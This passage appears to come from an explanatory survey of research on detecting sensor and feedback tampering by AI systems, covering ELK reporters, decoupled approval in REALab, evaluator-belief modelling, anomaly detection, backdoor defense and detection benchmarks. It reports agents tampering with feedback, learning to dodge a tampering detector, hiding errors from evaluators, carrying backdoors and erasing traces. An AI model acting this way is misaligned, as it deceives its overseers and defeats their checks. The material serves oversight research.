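The Alignment Research Center claims that these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. It was looking for a method that works in every case, so a single conceivable failure counted against a proposal. Someone protecting an actual diamond would care more about how likely a failure is. It is hard to imagine thieves who could fool cameras, a scale, a signed tag and unannounced visitors without leaving a trace.

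Each extra check raises the cost of a fake, even if someone could eventually defeat it. In the earlier example of a search through 10,000 plans, ten tampering plans shared the top scores with about 1.1 honest ones. Suppose an extra sensor exposes nine of those ten. The tampering share then falls from 90% to

1 / (1 + 1.1) ≈ 48%.

Another check that caught nine in ten of the remaining fakes would reduce it to about 8%. This assumes the two checks fail independently, which is plausible for a camera and a scale but not for two cameras facing the same screen. It also assumes that honest plans still reach the top scores.

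Extra checks can be useful even if they would fail in the worst case, as their defenders argue. But the case for them is weaker when an AI would disable the sensors, or harm the people who watch them, if it found a way. More checks may stop such an AI from acting, but its designers have to anticipate every method it might find, including methods no human thief could use. It would be better to design the AI so that it has no reason to look for these methods.

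### Decoupled approval

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action that tampers with feedback also receives the tampered feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method meant to break this link. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training then makes the action it asked about more or less likely, depending on the supervisor's answer.

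As in MONA, the supervisor's approval replaces later rewards, but this method also separates the action the supervisor judges from the action that might corrupt the judgement.

Suppose an agent can work or tamper. Working deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. Let p be the probability that the agent tampers.

| How the agent learns | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
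|---|---|---|
| The supervisor scores the action the agent takes | 1 | 10 |
| The supervisor scores a separately chosen action | 1 + 10p | 10p |

With ordinary feedback, tampering scores 9 points more than working. With decoupled approval, both scores rise by the same average amount, so working stays 1 point ahead for any value of p. On any single step, a question about tampering may coincide with actual tampering and get a score of 10. But a question about working is just as likely to coincide with it, so the effect cancels out over many steps. Uesato and colleagues prove that when tampering adds the same amount to every answer, it doesn't change the average update.

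They tested the method in REALab, the simulated world in which an agent can change its feedback by pushing blocks. The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
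|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval prevented tampering as well as a feedback channel out of the agent's reach did. The remaining 6% was probably accidental, since an agent can bump into the blocks while collecting apples. With Q-learning, a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Approval without decoupling removed most of the tampering because the agent no longer went out of its way to reach the blocks, but it still tampered with blocks it came across on its route.

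When a check is added to the reward, an agent can learn to evade it. The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent in data it hadn't been trained on. But when the researchers trained a new agent to avoid the detector's penalty, that agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could also use a detector to decide whether to release a system. They warn that an agent might learn to evade the detector during training, and developers would then wrongly think the tampering had stopped.

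The guarantee depends on tampering affecting every answer equally. An assistant might instead persuade its user that persuasion is helpful, which raises only the score for persuasion. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". Suppose, in the example above, that tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. Working then scores 1 on average and tampering scores 10p, so training favours tampering once p exceeds 10%. Below that, training still pushes p down. Decoupling may therefore protect a system only if it rarely tampers to begin with.

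The supervisor in the experiment was also unrealistically well informed, because the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to predict the results of actions that the agent never takes. Decoupling protects the supervisor's answer from interference but gives the supervisor no new information, so a SmartVault plan that fakes the video would still get a good rating.

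### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Developers can also reinterpret the feedback. If they know that the evaluators believed the robot hand was grasping the object, they can attribute the high ratings to grasping rather than to the hand's position.

Lang and colleagues work out how much such a correction can recover. As before, people's comparisons reveal only the values they expect from what they see, V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s). If developers know the belief B, they can search for true values G that would explain the same comparisons. But G may not be the only answer. Add to it any function D for which

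Σ B(s | o) × D(s) = 0 for every observation o,

and people with the new values would make exactly the same choices. (D must also be a possible sum of rewards for individual states.) More comparisons of the same observations can't resolve this ambiguity.

The software assistant that can hide its errors is an example. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Suppose people who see that log think the two cases equally likely, and value both at 11. Their choices reveal only the average, so they fit equally well with a value of 1 for an open success and 21 for a success with error messages off. If the installation works half the time, an AI trained on those wrong values would expect

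0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8

from hiding errors and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5 from recording them. It would hide errors even though the developers had modelled people's beliefs perfectly.

In four small simulations where standard RLHF chose a bad policy, the corrected version found the best one in three. In two of these successes, an assistant had to install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation left no message in the log. People who usually assumed that silence meant success trained the standard version to skip the installation. Suspicious people trained it to produce long logs that they disliked reading. The corrected version installed the library quietly in both cases, where the comparisons left no ambiguity. Some ambiguity remained in the third success, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

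Developers will rarely know B exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred values. Otherwise, some of the values that fit the feedback can lead to policies even worse than those that look best.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a person's beliefs in terms of features that people care about, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. It does this because nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible history of a complicated world. Suppose an evaluator gives a program a score of 1 because it works, without noticing its security flaw. Developers who know that the evaluator missed the flaw can infer that working code is worth 1, but they can't infer how the evaluator values flaws, so a reward for writing insecure code would also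 fit the feedback.

One more example can settle the matter. If the evaluator notices a flaw in another working program and scores it −9, then

1 + value of a flaw = −9,

so a flaw is worth −10. Developers can now correct the score of the original program from 1 to −9, although the evaluator never found its flaw. The evaluator doesn't have to notice every flaw, but must notice each kind of problem at least sometimes. For the vault, a staged theft that leaves the pedestal visibly empty might be enough to show that the owner dislikes theft.

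In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's preferences depend on how capable they think an AI is. Someone who expects a self-driving car to steer perfectly may prefer a short road along a cliff, while someone who expects mistakes may prefer a longer road inland. In the experiment, priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Such beliefs therefore affect feedback, and because they can change, a model of them may go out of date. The study did not test whether developers can correct for facts that evaluators couldn't see.

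*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes hidden states mathematically. A reward model whose only input is the current observation gives the same reward to two histories that end with the same picture. The paper gives the reward model an estimate of the hidden state, based on the history so far. Its bounds show that the benefit depends on how accurate those estimates are and how much preference data is available.

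Even a perfect account of the owner's values does not reveal which plans are thefts. The corrected reward has to depend on what really happened, so something has to recognise that the diamond was stolen even when the video looks fine. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* suggests using a large AI model that reads the full record of events. A second version of the model would imitate the evaluator's more limited understanding. Developers might create it by prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or by using a less capable copy saved earlier in training. The paper calls the proposal preliminary and notes that a model can imitate a person's answers without sharing that person's blind spots internally.

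## Finding tampering in the AI's own knowledge

A predictor that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so developers could look for it there instead of adding more checks. The two main approaches are to train the system to answer questions truthfully and to look for signs that its predictions have an unusual cause.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

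The obvious first attempt is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions instead of predicting video. Developers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, perhaps because a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is easy to spot. They hope it will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

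To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the owner also reasons with a Bayes net, which differs from the predictor's. The owner sees the actions and both parts of the video, and infers from them what happened in the room. A reporter could combine the two nets in either of these ways:

```
Direct translator:  predictor's hidden variables → owner's variables → answer
Human simulator:    video and actions → owner's own reasoning → answer
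```

If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and answers based on where it is. The human simulator works out what the owner would conclude from only the actions and the video, including the predicted part. If a screen hides an empty pedestal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

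The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers in training, because people label only the cases in which their own conclusions are correct, so more examples of the same kind can't separate them. Mistakes in the labels would even favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. If people are fooled in 20 of 10,000 examples, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,980.

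Developers could try to get better labels by asking one person to operate the vault, fool the other viewers and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but a viewer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this viewer will give the wrong answer. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred flaws, would match the operator's labels but still miss any tampering method that no human would think of.

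### The 2022 prize round

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose training methods that would produce the direct translator. The Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem if it overcame the counterexamples the Center had already listed. The Center found a new counterexample to each of the main prize-winning ideas.

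| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How a dishonest reporter could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that depend on the predictor's internal state | A direct translator distinguishes a real diamond from a faked one, and a human simulator doesn't | It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers contain useful information | It hides a code in answers that people can't check |
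| Penalise answers that change abruptly | A human simulator changes its answer at the moment a theft becomes invisible | The predictor's internal state may also change abruptly, which penalises honest answers |
| Penalise the use of many internal variables | The truth may depend on only a few of them | What a person would believe may depend on even fewer |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Honesty may be easiest for a simple predictor, and each later change is small | It imitates people whenever the predictor starts to model the world in a new way |

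The third proposal, by Sam Marks, is to penalize answers that switch suddenly when little has changed. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two milliseconds, between two frames of video. Little has changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe", so the penalty would count against it.

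The Center replied that the predictor might describe the world in something like sentences. Inserting "not" changes a sentence only slightly, but the new sentence can describe a very different world. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, and would be penalized for doing so.

Several of these counterexamples assume that imitating a person is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's account. The prize round provided no evidence that this is true of a real network. It mainly added to the list of ways a dishonest reporter could survive training. The Alignment Research Center had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how similar the proposals were.

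### Checking whether the usual reason still holds

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to detect tampering without translating the AI's knowledge into human terms. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, developers start with trusted examples in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to forecast pictures of a diamond in those cases. When a new plan also leads to a good picture, they test whether the same explanation accounts for it.

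Normally, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation no longer applies if a robber tampers with the camera or swaps the diamond for a matching fake between frames, as in the swapped chair example.

The method might even detect that a diamond has been swapped for an atom-for-atom copy, which no examination of the stone could reveal. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances. A theft is a huge disturbance, and the atoms end up in the same arrangement only because somebody put them there. A predictor that forecasts the swap would therefore have to use a different process to predict the final picture than it uses when the diamond is left alone.

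A toy example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally, one cell every four steps. One sensor sits at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75), so a glider that triggers the first will trigger the second 50 × 4 = 200 steps later. In the trusted examples, this delay always comes from one glider travelling between the sensors. But somebody could send a separate glider to each sensor, timed to arrive 200 steps apart. The sensors would give the same readings, and a successful detector would have to notice that the predictor computed those readings in a different way.

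This method flags inputs that the predictor handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. Ordinary anomaly detection flags any unusual input. The difference is useful for the vault because a capable AI will often propose new plans, and most of them may be honest. The method could still raise false alarms, because a plan that briefly hid the diamond under the floor while the thief searched the room would also break the usual explanation.

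The larger difficulty is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "explanation" for this purpose. The Alignment Research Center was still working on one when it set out the approach, and thought that finding the explanations might be impossible even with a good definition.

### A test that passes for two reasons

Even if the predictor's calculations differ for a safe diamond and a faked one, there might be no practical way to tell which calculation it used. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this worry with Fermat's test for prime numbers. For a chosen whole number a smaller than n, the number n passes the test if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a.

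Every prime passes. So do the Carmichael numbers mentioned earlier, whatever value of a the tester chooses. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, take any a that shares no factor with 561. Fermat proved that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the three factors of 561, the exponents p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all of them divide 560:

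- a⁵⁶⁰ = (a²)²⁸⁰, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3;
- a⁵⁶⁰ = (a¹⁰)⁵⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11;
- a⁵⁶⁰ = (a¹⁶)³⁵, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17.

So a⁵⁶⁰ − 1 is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 561, so 561 passes the test. (It also passes if a shares a factor with 561, because a and a⁵⁶¹ are then both divisible by that factor.) The calculation looks much the same whether a number passes because it is prime and has no smaller factors or, like 561, because of a coincidence among its factors.

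In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a good picture, a prime to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so somebody who tests numbers picked at random will seldom go wrong. But a search for a number greater than 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a will return 561 or another Carmichael number, because no prime meets those conditions. Likewise, an AI that searches for a plan that produces a good picture may find only tampering if the honest task is too hard.

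The Rabin–Miller test improves on Fermat's test by repeatedly halving the exponent. For a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be 560, so 561 is not prime. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test for centuries before finding this improvement in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive the stronger test automatically from the weaker one. Training might similarly produce a predictor that forecasts tampering without producing anything that can recognise it.

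If no efficient test existed, rewarding honest answers would not help, because training can't find a method that doesn't exist. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would have the same problem. In a sense, the predictor would not know whether the diamond was safe. The Alignment Research Center had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient test could tell apart. Even so, the post gives only about a 20% chance that different mechanisms can always be distinguished in a way that rules out sensor tampering.

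Even in that case, developers might be able to make the sensors so hard to fool that random actions would almost never succeed. An AI would then have to aim at tampering to achieve it. That aim might be detectable even if the predictor's forecasts showed no sign of tampering.

### What cryptography rules out

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on a related problem, defending against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a program behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. The paper uses backdoors as an analogy for an AI that behaves well in training and badly on rare occasions afterwards.

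The proof concerns a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a program f that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker writes a second program, f*, that disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

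The defender can read the whole program and run it on other inputs. With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is small enough compared with the variety of programs the attacker may use. One winning method is to learn several new copies of the program from random examples and check whether they agree with the original on the suspicious input.

With realistic computing power, the result depends on the kind of program. Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, are easy to defend if all inputs are equally likely. Suppose a tree has 1,000 endpoints, and the defender raises an alarm if the input reaches an endpoint that random inputs reach less than once in 100,000 tries. An ordinary input sets off the alarm at most 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% of the time. A well-hidden backdoor usually has to sit at one of these rare endpoints, because otherwise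 it would change the answers to too many other inputs. The defender only has to check how the tree arrived at its answer, without relearning the tree.

For general programs of reasonable size, however, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated, or scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. The attacker takes a program whose answers look random, changes its answer to one input, and obfuscates the result.

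This rules out an efficient detector that works for every program, but the vault's predictor may be much easier to read than the program in the proof. According to the paper, ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, although a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Developers also have information the defender lacks, including the training data and a record of the training process. In the proof, a defender who had the attacker's original secret key could easily detect the trigger. Unlike the attacker in the game, however, an AI that waits for a good moment to misbehave does not have to accept a random trigger.

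### The first benchmarks

Roger and colleagues tested on real networks whether developers could use a model's internal information to detect tampering. They built four datasets, including the Python vaults described earlier. Each has a trusted set, where the measurements are always right, and a wider untrusted set, where they may be wrong. The detector can learn from both sets, but for the untrusted set it gets only the measurements, not the true outcomes.

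| Dataset | Measurements | Example of a fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Three properties of a vault | The diamond is gone, but code imitates its properties | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | A bank's website, a call to the bank and a list of transactions | The AI forges the bank's website and the transactions | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
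| Rewritten texts | Three features that a particular instruction should add | Other instructions add similar features | The best method beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Programs | Tests of the program | A program that should add two numbers doubles the first, and passes 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | No method beat the baselines |

The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a random real success above a random fake one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The simple baselines were models trained either on the trusted set alone or to predict the measurements. The ceiling was the score of a model trained on the true outcomes, which a developer would not have in practice.

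The method that did best overall uses failed tampering attempts, such as when somebody hacks only one of two cameras and the pictures disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases. They then used it on cases where all the measurements looked good. The method works if the network's internal activity is similar for successful and failed tampering.

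Training on the trusted set alone is the simplest kind of honesty training. It teaches a model to be right where people can check and relies on that accuracy carrying over to harder cases. On the stories, a probe trained this way did clearly worse than guessing, so it tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

The paper is inconsistent about its best result. According to its conclusions, some methods almost matched the ceiling on the diamonds, but according to its results section, none came close. The failures on the last two datasets are also hard to interpret, because the models were not very good at predicting the measurements there and the datasets contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind.

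These experiments did not test an AI that was trying to avoid detection. The researchers wrote or generated the tampering in advance, whereas the agent in the REALab experiment learned to evade a detector once evasion was rewarded. The approach also needs several measurements of the same outcome, which may not exist for the most important tasks. It is easy to run several tests on a program or check a bank balance in three ways, but much less clear how to get several measurements of whether a plan for the next 20 years is wise.

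### Models with a hidden habit

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on models trained to answer correctly when the question mentioned a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned a name from another group, such as Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from the first group, and then had to pick out the second-group cases among hard questions with new names.

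In an earlier version of the task, every normal question mentioned Alice, so a detector could do well by noticing that her name was missing. Detection generally became harder when the researchers used 16 names for each group.

A typical detector measures how far the model's internal activity lies from its average on the trusted questions. It gives more weight to directions in which that activity normally varies little:

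distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the activity on the new question, written as a list of numbers, μ is the trusted average, and Σ records how the numbers usually vary together. On average, this detector scored 0.82 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.74 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Scores varied widely by subject, as these averages over all the detectors show:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
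|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. Similar probes had worked much better on "sleeper agents", models that other researchers had trained to misbehave deliberately. A probe for falsehood may therefore miss a model that follows a bad rule. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and more realistic tests.

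A score in this range would not protect the vault from a thorough search. Suppose a detector catches 75% of tampering plans and wrongly flags 25% of honest ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. In the earlier search through 10,000 plans, ten tampering plans shared the top scores with about 1.1 honest ones. After the owner discards every flagged plan, about 2.5 tampering plans and 0.8 honest ones remain, so

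chance that a remaining top plan tampers ≈ 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.8) ≈ 76%.

The detector reduces that chance only from 90% to about 76%. It would be more useful against a system that tampers occasionally and isn't searching for the best-looking plan.

Models can also register that something is wrong without reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested this by changing a model's answer while the model was still writing it. In all 19 models, surprisal rose after the change, meaning the models gave lower probabilities to the words that followed. Most answers strayed from their original direction, and some models repaired the answer without comment. Almost none of the models reported that anybody had interfered. When a model mentioned the oddity, it blamed something innocent, such as a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing.

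The gap between the internal signal and the report resembles the one a direct translator is supposed to close. But a rise in surprisal is weak evidence that a model represents tampering. An out-of-place word makes the rest of a sentence harder to predict, regardless of how it got there, so even a probe that read this signal perfectly might not be able to tell sabotage from a typing error.

### Tampering and then forgetting

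All of these methods work only if the information is still in the system when somebody looks for it. An AI could tamper with the camera and then erase every record of it. If the owner later asked whether the video was accurate, even a perfectly honest reporter would say yes, because the system would contain no evidence of the tampering.

The natural response is for the owner to ask, before the AI acts, whether its plan will interfere with the camera or with the AI's own memory, and to reject the plan if the answer is yes. The SmartVault's design allows this because the predictor evaluates each plan in advance. To forecast the final picture, the predictor has to follow the whole plan, including the tampering and the erasure of the AI's memory.

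This works only if the part of the system that the owner questions understands the plan. A planner might produce a plan that misleads both the predictor and the owner, or it might hand the work to another AI whose methods the predictor can't foresee. The owner could question the planner too, but the important reasoning might then happen in some other part of the system, and in the worst case this continues however many parts the owner questions. Developers who expect to avoid this regress are relying on training to keep the reasoning where they can inspect it.

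Many current agents also don't present a complete plan before they start. They choose each step after seeing the result of the last, so a single question at the beginning would not be enough. The owner would have to ask again before every step that could affect a sensor or a record, including steps that only later turn out to be part of the tampering.
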